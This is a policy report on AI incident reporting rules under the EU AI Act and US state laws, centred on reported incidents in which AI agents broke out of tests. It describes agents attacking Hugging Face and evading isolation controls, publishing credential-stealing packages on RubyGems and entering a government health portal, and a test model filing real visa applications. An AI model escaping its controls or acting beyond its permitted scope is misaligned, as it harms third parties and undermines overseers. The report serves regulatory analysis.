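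The reporting period under Article 73 starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A town that deploys a system and waits two weeks before telling its supplier about an incident may therefore leave the supplier only one day to report it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also investigate the incident, but it has to inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could hide the cause. This can conflict with the wish to fix a dangerous fault at once, which the provider can resolve by sending an early, incomplete report.

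Medical device providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights law under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because device law has its own reporting rules for injuries. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will mostly report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

### Which duties apply now

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. For high-risk systems, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed other duties for these systems, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't postpone Article 73, but it does delay until December 2027 or August 2028 the rules that determine which systems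 are high-risk. Article 73 is therefore most likely in force but with almost nothing to apply to.

Because of the exemption for products already on sale, a private hospital could keep using an old product for years without its supplier ever having a duty under the Act to report an incident.

Guidance on how to apply Article 73 is also behind schedule. The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue it, but released a draft for comment on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers will need one.

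### Did OpenAI have to report?

OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal journal *Lawfare*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report this, but that a company might face no consequences for not reporting a similar event.

1. Article 55 depends on the definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems with a particular purpose and never adapted to general-purpose models.
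2. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of rights. That leaves harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover the break-in.
3. However, the Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches. They give as an example a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, so the model can be the attacker as well as the victim.
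4. The purpose of reporting is to keep regulators informed about systemic risk, and the EU's courts interpret laws in the light of their purpose.
5. The break-in was serious. About 1,200 agents were involved, of which some 700 joined the attack, and they got around controls meant to isolate them.

The third step is the most open to challenge. Neither document binds a court, and the wording in the guidelines is breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most readers would first take to mean an attack on the model. The fourth step partly compensates for this, because a regulator told only about stolen models would miss much of the danger.

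The Act generally covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Bastians and Herbosch get around this by pointing to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI had released on 9 July 2026, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Because the law covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", Sol's part is enough to bring the whole event under the Act, and a useful report then has to describe the unreleased model too. This argument would not have worked if OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model.

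Other incidents suggest the concern is real. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public repository for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. It also hasn't said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

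### Are tests exempt?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers say this puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents outside the Act's scope. The exclusion has a good purpose, since a company should be able to experiment on a model without preparing it for sale, but it is harder to defend once the experiment damages somebody else's computers.

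Bastians and Herbosch reply that the Act itself requires providers to attack their own models in tests, so an activity can't fall outside the Act just because it is a test. The exclusion also ends when a model goes on sale, which again makes Sol's release date important. A third, weaker reply is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. It is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use, and no such trial was planned here.

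The Commission may avoid the question of reporting. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, to open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to assess risk doesn't depend on the definition of a serious incident. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

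Officially, there is no such investigation yet. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It sent the requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since, and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

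### Proposals for wider reporting

Fischer and Presta's survey for the Center for European Policy Analysis, *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), finds that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test. California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. All three states define these incidents in essentially the same way, and no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

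*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the definition's four categories require physical harm or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it meets this test, although the purpose of a report is to start such an investigation.

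Voluntary reporting has been slow. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the health portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for the delay. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about its own break-ins, and did so after a newspaper asked.

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces this to a case at Anthropic. A model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, none of which was processed. This would hardly count as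 a critical safety incident in California, but a regulator would want to hear about such a near miss.

The most detailed proposal is for California, where the governor has ordered a review of the definition. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the legal research institute LawAI, would replace judgements about catastrophic risk with events that anyone can recognise. Developers would report whenever a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, or when someone gains unauthorised access to an unreleased model, whether or not harm follows. They would also report near misses, keep evidence for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

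These proposals would produce more reports, but somebody still has to learn from them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report. Air accident investigators, by contrast, don't rely on the airline's account. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* identifies another gap: the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system failing once, whereas harm can build up through many small failures among interacting systems.

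### The cost of too many reports

A wider duty to report incidents can leave a regulator knowing less. Suppose an authority has the staff to study 200 reports a year. Under a narrow duty, it receives 200 and finds all ten that reveal a new danger. A wider duty brings in 2,000 reports, of which 15 reveal a new danger. If the authority can't tell which to read first, it studies one in ten and finds one or two of the 15. Staff who are writing reports also have less time to fix the faults they are reporting.

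The European Commission's draft guidance would require reports of rights violations only when they significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The guidance also explains how to avoid duplicate reports under several laws. The scale threshold makes sense as a way to save officials' time, but it could leave a case unreported when a hiring program rejects a single applicant because of her religion.

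Arnold and Llerena suggest a better compromise, collecting most near misses in periodic, partly anonymous reports and keeping urgent deadlines for emergencies. If the water plant supplier has 100 plants, its limiters block nearly 90 dangerous doses a year. Reporting each one separately would waste everybody's time. The authority could use a quarterly count, with a description of anything new, to tell whether the controllers were getting worse.

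A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a risk assessment triggers the duty, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. Bastians and Herbosch suggest protecting companies that report from penalties, as aviation does. That makes sense for honest mistakes, but a company that was reckless shouldn't escape the consequences by reporting.

### What recalls of medical devices show

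Medical devices have had a system of this kind for decades, so their record gives some idea of what AI regulators can expect. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

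Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no *clinical validation*, meaning evidence from patients that the device works. Most devices reach the American market by a route that requires them to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new study of patients. The early recalls are consistent with customers finding faults that a clinical study could have found first.

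The link doesn't prove that missing validation studies cause recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. Devices with and without validation may also differ in how widely hospitals use them. Many of the 950 devices were fairly new and hadn't had time to be recalled, so the share that companies eventually recall will probably be higher than 6.3%.

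A recall is also weak evidence of how much harm it prevented. In American usage the word includes software corrections, so a recalled device may never leave the hospital. For example, if a program reads 100,000 scans a year and misreads one in 1,000, and one misreading in 20 injures a patient, it injures five people a year. A recall prevents ten injuries if nobody would otherwise have noticed the fault for two years, but fewer than one if the radiologists would have noticed within a month. The recall record would look the same in both cases. A program with the same fault would have no recall record if nobody had found the fault.
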